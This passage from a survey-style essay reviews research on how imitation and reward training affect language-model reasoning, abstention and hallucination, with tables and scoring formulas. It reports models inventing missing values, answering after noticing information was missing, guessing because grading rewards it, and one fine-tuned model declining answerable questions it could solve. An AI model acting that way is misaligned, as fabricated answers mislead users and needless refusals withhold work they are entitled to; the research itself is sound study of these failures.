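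### What the student takes from its teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and separated the 22,222 with correct answers from the 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of students trained only on the correct ones. They also improved on the training problems themselves instead of learning the wrong answers to them. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13 per cent of those problems before training, 36.4 per cent after training on correct solutions and 34.6 per cent after training on wrong ones.

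Yu and colleagues infer that students mainly learn how to behave while reasoning, and learn fewer of the particular facts. The comparison slightly favors the wrong chains, because they come more often from hard problems and may be sound up to the last few lines. Like the earlier experiments on damaged chains, it measures only final answers. But if students learn habits more readily than facts, how the teacher reasons should matter a great deal.

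Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. Each teacher wrote reasoning chains, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They then trained four base models on each teacher's chains, using the same settings. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

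| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Students trained on the DeepSeek-R1 chains performed worse, although those chains were much easier to fit. Training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 per token on them and to about 0.6 on the others. The lower loss does not mean that the student learned more, because the texts differ and routine calculation is easy to predict. After training, about three quarters of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 chains had a loss below 0.1. Words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", were still hard to predict in both sets, with average losses of 1.5 and 1.8. The result also counts against the simplest reading of *Shape of Thought*, that a student learns best from the text most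 natural to it.

Li and colleagues used another model to label each step of the models' reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 33.3 per cent of steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Another proposal immediately followed 53 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's proposals, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning learned this pattern, and on new problems they often jumped between ideas without working any of them out and sometimes returned to one that had already failed.

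To test whether this branching caused the lower scores, Li and colleagues removed the half of the DeepSeek-R1 chains with the highest share of steps containing words such as "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4 to 59.6 per cent. Training on only the removed half lowered it to 56.2. Removing the longest fifth of the chains instead lowered it to 54.5, so length alone was not the problem. This is good evidence that branching does harm, but the filter closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the teachers, so something else in gpt-oss-120b's chains must also have helped.

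In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) study the length of models' reasoning. The first phrase in the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who tries to copy the walk of the people of Handan and forgets his own. Hu and colleagues gave arithmetic, logic and everyday causal problems to DeepSeek-R1, six of its students and the instruction-tuned versions of the students' base models. They then correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people had taken on the same problems. A high correlation means that a model writes more on problems that people find harder.

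The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models, but 0.34 for the students. The students had learned to write at length, but were worse than their teacher at matching length to what a problem needed. Their average accuracy was still higher than that of the instruction-tuned models, at 90.0 per cent compared with 85.7.

Hu and colleagues also claim that distillation multiplies a model's output by about 2.44, however hard the problem is. They got that number by fitting a line through six pairs of model averages, each measuring tokens per correct answer, so it can't show what happens from one problem to the next. They further conclude that humanlike effort emerges from reinforcement learning and not from imitation. To support this, they would need to compare the students with a small model trained by reinforcement learning, because the only teacher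 in their study that reasons at length is many times larger than its students.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Unneeded reasoning mostly wastes computation when a problem is solvable, but it can do more harm when the question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

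In one study, two reasoning models abstained on average 24 per cent less than the instruction-tuned models from which they were built. The two were a version of Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 1,000 long chains of reasoning. Because both learned by imitation alone and each was compared with its own starting model, this is better evidence about distillation than the tables of factual accuracy, although it rests on only two pairs.

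The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects the models were trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of ordinary test problems by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing values and calculated from them. In many of their reasoning chains, the models expressed doubt but left it out of the final answer.

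A likely cause is how developers select the training chains. They usually keep a chain only if it ends in the correct answer, so every training problem has an answer. The rules "work until you reach a number" and "give a number if the information is sufficient" then fit the examples equally well, just as the two readings of the face cards did in the card game. If the student learns the first rule, it has to invent any missing value to continue, so rule overfitting leads directly to a hallucination. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this explanation. Training one student on the usual chains and another on a mixture that includes unanswerable problems would test it.

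Tülu 3, an openly released series of models, gives some indirect support. Its imitation stage improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, which Kirichenko and colleagues think were rare in the data. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, also reduced abstention, so the problem isn't limited to imitation.

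*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) broadens this result by comparing six pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1's student based on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt for every model included a warning that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned models were generally better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the change to reasoning training, but part of it may reflect better answers to the solvable questions, and most of the pairs differ in more than distillation.

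The models usually had enough information to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their chains, then kept reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, although their answers do not reflect this. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) detects the failure by asking a model to reconstruct the question from the chain alone. If the chain includes an invented weight of 10 kilograms for the dog, the reconstructed question will differ from the original, and the method flags the answer. For DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, the method correctly decided whether to answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the best existing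 method.

More thinking does not affect abstention in a consistent way, and what a model has learned to do when it lacks an answer seems to matter more. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning chains from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student hallucinated less on factual questions when it thought for longer, mostly because it declined more of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated more on SimpleQA when it thought for longer, and 95 per cent of its new hallucinations came from questions it had previously left unanswered. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other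 models, but a larger thinking budget did not raise the rate.

Further training after distillation can change that behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models, including the Llama-based student, rewarding them for the right outcome and penalising them for continuing to reason after they had established whether information was missing. The models' abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average, their chains became 44 per cent shorter, and they remained about as good at answering. About 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, and all came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

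## Models trained by reward that memorise their own errors

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation when the values of the cards changed, and the models that Yao and colleagues found most accurate on trivia had been trained with both. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that models trained by reward also learn to state falsehoods, which they generated themselves. This suggests that copying is not the whole problem, because a model trained by reward writes its own chains and does not have to copy facts or steps that only a demonstrator could have supplied.

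### How a false statement earns a reward

In their example, the correct answer to a question is Mount Everest. The model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both statements and answers correctly. If some of the other attempts at the question were wrong, GRPO makes this whole rollout more likely, including the words that put Everest in Arizona. The model may then be more likely to say "Arizona" when someone asks where Mount Everest is.

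Real chains are less absurd. One model had to name the island between the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. It first took these to be the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then corrected the second to the American Falls and gave the right answer, "Goat Island". In its reasoning, it also wrote that people sometimes count the island as part of the "Niagara National Forests", which do not exist, and it never corrected this. Across the six models in the study, 27 to 55 per cent of the sentences in correct rollouts contained a false statement.

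### The memorisation score

To find out whether the models remembered these falsehoods, Atmakuru and Goyal had GPT-4.1-mini pick a false statement h from a correct rollout and turn it into a multiple-choice question. The false statement counts as the "right" option, and the other three options are distractors. They saved the model at the start of training and at eight later points, and gave each version the question. Let a(Mⱼ, h) be 1 if version j chooses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the last version saved before the model wrote h, and let T be the final version. The memorisation score is

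m(h) = (1 / (T − p)) Σⱼ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(M_p, h)

where the sum runs over the versions from p + 1 to T. Suppose the model writes a falsehood between the third and fourth save. If version 3 doesn't choose it and four of the five later versions do, the score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Averaged over many statements, the score gives the rise in recall, in percentage points.

The six open models, from the Qwen and Olmo families, had 4 to 30 billion parameters. For TriviaQA, training by reward began from the finished models that the developers had released. For QuALITY, a set of questions about 265 stories and articles, it began from base models after extra pretraining on the texts and a short stage of imitation. Each set supplied 3,609 training questions.

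A model might become more likely to choose any plausible falsehood simply because training makes it more confident in all its answers. To control for this, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from the models' chains on 1,000 other questions per set, which they never used for training. They also tested statements from training rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points.

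| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts with a correct answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Training rollouts with a wrong answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both sets, recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the control. Recall of these falsehoods rose by at least 3.19 points for every model on each set.

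On QuALITY, the control is weaker than these figures suggest. The models already chose the control falsehoods 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the falsehoods that training was about to reward. Afterwards the figures were 80.2 and 79.2 per cent, so the rewarded falsehoods only rose to about the control's level. Part of the initial gap may come from timing, because the control statements came from the same saved version that answered the "before" question, while the rewarded ones came from a slightly later version. The wrong-answer rollouts are a better comparison, because they come from the same training run and differ in the reward. Recall of their falsehoods stayed level or fell, which is good evidence that the reward caused the rise.

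The effect was also hard to remove. The models still retained falsehoods from early in training after a second pass through the questions. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, and PPO gave about the same scores as GRPO. Meanwhile, over the two passes, the models' accuracy on new questions rose by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA.

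Falsehoods from harder questions generally had higher scores, possibly because of how GRPO weights rollouts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With eight rollouts per question and rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6. When seven of the eight are correct, each gets 0.125 / 0.33, or about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a correct rollout most strongly when it is the only one in its group. In mathematics that rollout may contain a method worth learning, but in trivia it may be a lucky recollection surrounded by errors.

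### What a multiple-choice question can establish

A model that chooses a false option would not necessarily state it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and interpret only the change in recall. The limitation matters most on QuALITY, where none of the 200 questions checked included the truth among the distractors. The model had to choose between four false options, and it may have chosen its own because the other three were less plausible.

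Two further measurements come closer to ordinary use. The probability of writing a rewarded falsehood in response to the original question rose sharply after the update that rewarded it, with no comparable rise in the control. Of 200 TriviaQA questions checked by hand, 39 happened to include the truth among the options. On these 39, the models chose the truth 27 times and the falsehood 8 times before training, but 15 and 14 times after one pass. The sample is small, but in it the models gave up some correct beliefs for their own errors.

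In another test, "None of the above" replaced one of the distractors. The models chose it 7.23 points less often after training rewarded the falsehood, while the average change for the control was 0.07 points. For falsehoods from wrong-answer rollouts, the models chose "None of the above" more often after training. Rewarding a falsehood therefore made the models less likely to reject it, as well as more likely to recall it.

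### Statements the model took back

Retracting a falsehood did almost nothing to stop models from memorising it. On TriviaQA, recall rose by about 3.8 points for retracted falsehoods and 3.9 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. A manual check found 87 per cent of the "retracted" labels correct, so labelling errors could hide a small difference but not a large one. A likely reason is that training strengthens the claim and its retraction as separate pieces of text. A model asked directly where Everest is has been trained on the false claim, but it answers without the chain of reasoning in which the correction followed.

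The form of a model's reasoning chains, including the habit of proposing and retracting, seems to carry over from the imitation stage to reward training. Developers put long chains with explicit changes of mind into earlier stages of training because these help with mathematics and code, and the released models that Atmakuru and Goyal used for TriviaQA already backtracked often before reward training. For QuALITY, they had GPT-4.1-mini write the imitation data as explanations of about four sentences with no deliberate changes of mind, and the resulting models rarely backtracked during reinforcement learning.

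Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments don't show how much that stage contributes to the false memories. Showing this would require training the same model on chains with and without retractions and then applying the same reward, which they did not do. Their QuALITY results suggest that backtracking isn't necessary for false memories, since those models rarely backtracked and had the higher memorisation scores.

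The QuALITY data may have encouraged falsehoods in a different way. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations with access to the full story and the correct answer. The student saw only the question, the title and the author's name, and had to recall the story from its extra pretraining. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg warned about this mismatch. It could help explain why 44 to 55 per cent of the sentences in correct QuALITY rollouts were false, compared with 27 to 46 per cent on TriviaQA. But the study has no count of false sentences from before the imitation stage, so this is still a guess.

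Imitation can teach a model a false claim that it would never have written itself, whereas reward can only strengthen falsehoods the model has already produced. Checking every sentence before giving the reward would be an obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work for long chains of reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal add that penalising every false statement might also suppress the exploration that makes these chains useful in mathematics.

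### Learning not to decline

Reward training can also stop a model from saying that a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. In the standard version, every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" was never rewarded.

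Their example begins with a solvable problem. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The numbers ran from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", other answers fit too. After standard training, a model given the incomplete version assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. Its arithmetic is correct and 37 is one possible answer, but the problem doesn't state that there were 18 numbers.

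Refusals became rarer in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Shi and colleagues write that training can cut refusals by more than 80 per cent, but this is a relative figure, and the models did not refuse often before training. The researchers counted only the exact reply "I don't know" in the required format, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have counted as answering.

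They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two versions, with standard training first.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
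| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

A small change in the training data was enough to make three of the models decline most unanswerable problems, but the smallest model did so only when such problems made up about 30 per cent of the data. Accuracy fell slightly more on harder problems, by 3 to 10 points on a set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Some training examples may also have taught the wrong behaviour, since a manual check found about 13 per cent of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable.

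The models declined the incomplete mathematics problems and still solved most of the complete ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. The factual questions in the test were all unanswerable, so they don't establish Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. A model that declined everything except mathematics problems would have scored 100 per cent on them.

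The distilled models in AbstentionBench also invented missing values, and one suspected cause was that every problem in their training had an answer. Here, reward training that also lacked unanswerable problems produced the same behaviour without any demonstrations to copy. Models can therefore learn without imitation to fill in missing information and to apply the rule "work until you reach a number" to problems that cannot be answered.

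Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) combine the two kinds of training in *Abstain-R1*. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 chains, some of which end by declining to answer and naming the missing information. In reinforcement learning, the model then earned 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost a point for "I don't know". The resulting model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But the scheme still encourages guessing on answerable questions that are too hard for the model, because a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know".

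### Why guessing scores better

Most tests of language models create the same incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice. Guessing a random date for someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. In their trial, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

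They propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Below the threshold, "I don't know", which scores 0, is the better reply. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.)

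Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Two models can both answer 60 of them correctly but can only guess at the other 40. One leaves those 40 blank, and the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 (threshold 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| −3 (threshold 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

The model that made 30 false statements scores higher under ordinary grading. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. They prefer changing how these benchmarks are scored to adding new hallucination tests, which developers could neglect in favour of the better-known rankings.

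The arithmetic correctly describes an incentive, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model to measure its effect. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, calls the work entirely theoretical (Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The experiments by Kang and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, since their model guessed or abstained according to which earned more reward. GRPO also does not discourage "I don't know" equally on all questions. If all eight attempts at a question fail, "I don't know" scores no worse than the guesses, so training does not discourage it. It becomes less likely only when at least one attempt succeeds, so training should discourage it most consistently on questions that the model can sometimes answer.

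Grading can explain why false statements survive later training, but many begin in the base model. Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on a base model's errors. They use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model generates false statements at a rate at least twice this classifier's error rate. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The limit does not apply after later training, which can make the model less calibrated and teach it to decline to answer. Vempala says that such training could, in principle, reduce hallucination to zero.

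### Commercial models in 2026

Models from the leading developers still make errors of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested models from four families on 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one tempting but unworkable. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6 per cent of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8, Claude on 16.2 and DeepSeek on 36.4.

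A second test had 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. On the hardest version, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models often answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately, so many of these errors came from failing to use information the models had.

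"Walk if it is close" is usually good advice, and applying it to the car wash looks much like rule overfitting. The paper attributes such errors to frequent associations in pretraining text. But commercial models also go through imitation and several kinds of reward training, and the error rates of the finished models do not show which stage caused the errors. Both tests also forced a choice between two answers, so they do not measure how often the models would abstain.

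## Tests that separate a learned rule from a memorised one

To find out which stage of training caused a model's errors, a developer needs the training data, the model from before fine-tuning and several tests. Memorisation, rule overfitting, weak arithmetic and answers in the wrong format can all produce the same low score.

### Test questions in the training data

The first step is to search the training data for the test questions. Exact copies are easy to find, but some training questions are worded differently and need the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. They searched all the fine-tuning data and 1 per cent of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming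 tasks, and of 76 per cent of a set of CodeForces competition problems. Standard filters, all applied together, removed only 10.9 per cent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP.

Examining the model is not a good substitute for examining its training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most methods for detecting contamination do little better than chance on reasoning models fine-tuned on chains of thought for the test questions.

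Keeping half of a benchmark out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 on both halves. Accuracy on a second set of detective stories stayed at about 28 per cent, so the gain on the unseen half may not reflect a general improvement in reasoning. They recommend always reporting a second benchmark of this kind. The comparison is only useful if the model starts well above chance, though, and guessing would have scored 24 per cent on the detective stories, so the model may have been too weak at them for any improvement to show. On MBPP, the gain did carry over to a related benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55 to 67 per cent, so a model may still have learned something else even when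 contamination makes its score hard to interpret.

### The starting model and the reworded question

Running every test on the model as it was before fine-tuning shows whether a weakness is new. In the problem with the parallel lines, for example, the model already confused the angles before fine-tuning. This comparison is least useful when the starting score is very low. A score of 2 per cent can barely fall, and if it rises to 30 per cent, the model may have learned only the answer format.

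Scoring can change the result as much as training does. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, scored answers both by matching their text to the correct answer and by comparing meanings. On one set of factual questions, asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 30 to 37 per cent by text and from 40 to 77 by meaning. On TriviaQA, the same instruction raised the text score by 2.2 points but lowered the meaning score by 0.4. Comparing meanings isn't clearly better than matching text, since a different reasoning prompt also scored 37 per cent by text on the first set but only 39 by meaning. The simplest safeguard is to read a sample of the answers.

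The next test changes how the solution begins but keeps the answer. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) left the training question unchanged and started the model's solution with "First" or "We know that", which the training solution did not contain. A model that can solve the problem should be able to continue from either. Two fine-tuned models that were almost perfect on the training questions without these openings did much worse with them. An awkward opening might lower any model's accuracy, so it helps to try the same openings on unseen questions. If accuracy falls as much there, memorisation isn't the cause. Passing this test proves little, as with the renamed logic puzzles, because a model that has memorised the answer can also pass.

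### A changed condition

A stronger test changes a condition so that the answer changes too. In an invented example, two models have been trained on shop problems in which each discount applies to the current price. Both solve 90 per cent of familiar problems. A test of 100 problems then adds a notice that every discount is a percentage of the original price, and both models get 30 right. When the same answers are scored by the old rule, as in the card game, one model gets 88 right and the other gets 10.

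The first model's two scores add up to more than 100 because both rules give the same answer on the 20 problems that have only one cut.

| Answer given | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under both rules | 20 | 6 |
| Correct under the new rule only | 10 | 24 |
| Correct under the old rule only | 68 | 4 |
| Correct under neither | 2 | 66 |

On the 80 problems where the rules differ, the first model gives the old rule's answer 68 times. It can still do the arithmetic but applies the rule from its training, which is rule overfitting. The second model gives the old rule's answer only four times, so the old rule can't explain most of its failures. It also fails 14 of the 20 problems with a single cut, where the notice doesn't change the answer. Something else about the new prompts may have caused these failures, or the model may have started writing answers in a form that the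 grading program rejects. Finding out would require reading the 66 answers that fit neither rule.

Even the first model's result is evidence against fine-tuning only if the starting model followed the notice more often than the first model did. The method also needs questions with many possible answers, because when the two rules disagree on a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer matches the old rule.

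Altering the problem may also make it harder, as the higher card values did. One control is to train another copy of the model on the new rule. If that copy also gets only 30 per cent right, the problems may be too hard for the model however it is trained. But difficulty alone would not make a model give the old rule's answer 68 times out of 80.

### Missing information

Removing a fact that the problem needs tests whether the model notices that it can't give a definite answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of response. Asked about the dog whose weight is missing, a model might:

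- answer "50 milligrams", having silently invented a weight;
- answer "50 milligrams, assuming she weighs 10 kilograms";
- say that it can't tell;
- give a conditional answer, "5 milligrams for each kilogram she weighs";
- ask what she weighs.

The exact match that Shi and colleagues used would count the last two as failures, although they are the most useful replies.

A model can fail this test because it didn't notice the gap or because it noticed and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures by having another model read the reasoning chains. The models they tested abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the rate for one version of Qwen3 from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. But the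 trained model noticed the gap in 77.8 per cent of cases, so it still answered at least 14 per cent of the questions after noticing that information was missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more often, with little increase in wrong abstentions. Some failures to abstain may therefore come from a tendency to answer by default. Their automatic judge matched human labels on 88 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models could come from its errors.

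The test also needs answerable questions, to catch a model that declines too often. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests answers based on retrieved documents, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised correct abstentions from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent. But the model then attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1 to 22.7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, it had correctly answered 43.2 per cent of the answerable questions it now declined.

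### Results across training

All of these results can depend on which checkpoint is tested. Spiesberger and colleagues mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR problems into ordinary fine-tuning data at a realistic rate. After five passes through the data, Olmo 3 did no better on the unseen problems than a copy trained without the duplicates. After ten, it was 11.4 points ahead, partly because the other copy had got worse. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) studies grokking, in which generalisation improves only after the model has finished memorising. A test run at the moment of memorisation would therefore underestimate how well the model eventually generalises.

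Kang and colleagues use the course of training to distinguish questions that a model learned to solve from those whose solutions it only copied. After each pass, they sample the model's solutions to every training question and record the share with the correct final answer. They also measure the perplexity of the training solution y, which has n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) log p_θ(y | x) )

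Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token and higher when it is not. Kang and colleagues treat a solution as memorised once its perplexity is no longer above a threshold p. If Aⱼ is the accuracy on a question after pass j, and Pⱼ the perplexity, the pre-memorisation accuracy after pass m is

min( max_{j ≤ m} Aⱼ · 1[Pⱼ > p], A_m )

This is the best accuracy the model reached before it memorised the solution. The minimum lowers the score if the model later got worse at the question. The table shows two invented questions with a threshold of 1.2.

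| Accuracy / perplexity | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 1.5 | 1.0 / 1.05 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 1.0 / 1.05 | 0.1 |

After the third pass, the model answers both questions perfectly. It had already solved the first in its own words, but it could hardly solve the second until it had memorised the solution.

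Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on GSM8K and on a set of competition problems, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and the number of passes through it. Average pre-memorisation accuracy accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in test accuracy. It also predicted which questions the models would fail when their answers had to begin with "First" or "We know that". When the researchers used it to choose which questions to reword for extra training data, they needed half to two thirds as much data as with random selection.

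These figures slightly overstate how well the measure predicts test accuracy. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best predictions, although a threshold chosen using only one to three runs also worked well on the others. The learning rates differed by a factor of up to 1,000, which produced very good and very bad models, and such large differences are easier to predict than small ones. The test questions also came from the same source as the training questions. A model that always takes percentages from the tag price could solve every single-discount training problem in its own words and get a perfect pre-memorisation accuracy on those problems. The measure distinguishes copying from solving, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned a rule with the right scope.

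### Calibration error

The tests so far show whether a model is wrong. To find out whether it signals its doubt, researchers often use expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group and n is the total. The next table has invented figures for 100 answers.

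| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The calibration error is 0.19, mostly because the model is too sure of its most confident answers. Real errors can be about this large. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B stated an average confidence of 0.917 on trivia questions but was right 72.3 per cent of the time, which gave an error of 0.194. During reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration, its stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while the error moved between 0.121 and 0.222 because accuracy rose and fell. The lower errors during the run were therefore not evidence that the model had learned to judge its own answers.

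A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the invented table is right 65 per cent of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, its calibration error would be zero. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For a method that detects errors, AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one.

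When the model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning should match how often the model solves the problem, while confidence afterwards should reflect whether this particular solution is right. If a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, 0.3 is the right figure before it starts, but too high after a failed attempt and too low after a successful one.

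Training can make calibration worse or better. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy but left overall calibration worse than the base model's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the best calibration when the model imitated reasoning only from correct responses but learned confidence from all of them. Calibration was weaker when the model learned confidence from correct responses alone, probably because they contain few cases where low confidence is justified.

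### Agreement between samples

Asking the same question many times, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, can also reveal doubtful answers. A model that is equally likely to guess London or Edinburgh for a Victorian novel will name the same city in all 15 samples only about one time in 16,000.

A memorised error can be consistent across samples. If training has raised the probability of a wrong answer to 0.99, there is an 86 per cent chance that all 15 samples will repeat it. Every sample comes from the same parameters, so sampling again doesn't provide independent evidence. The first of the two invented shop models might give the old rule's answer every time.

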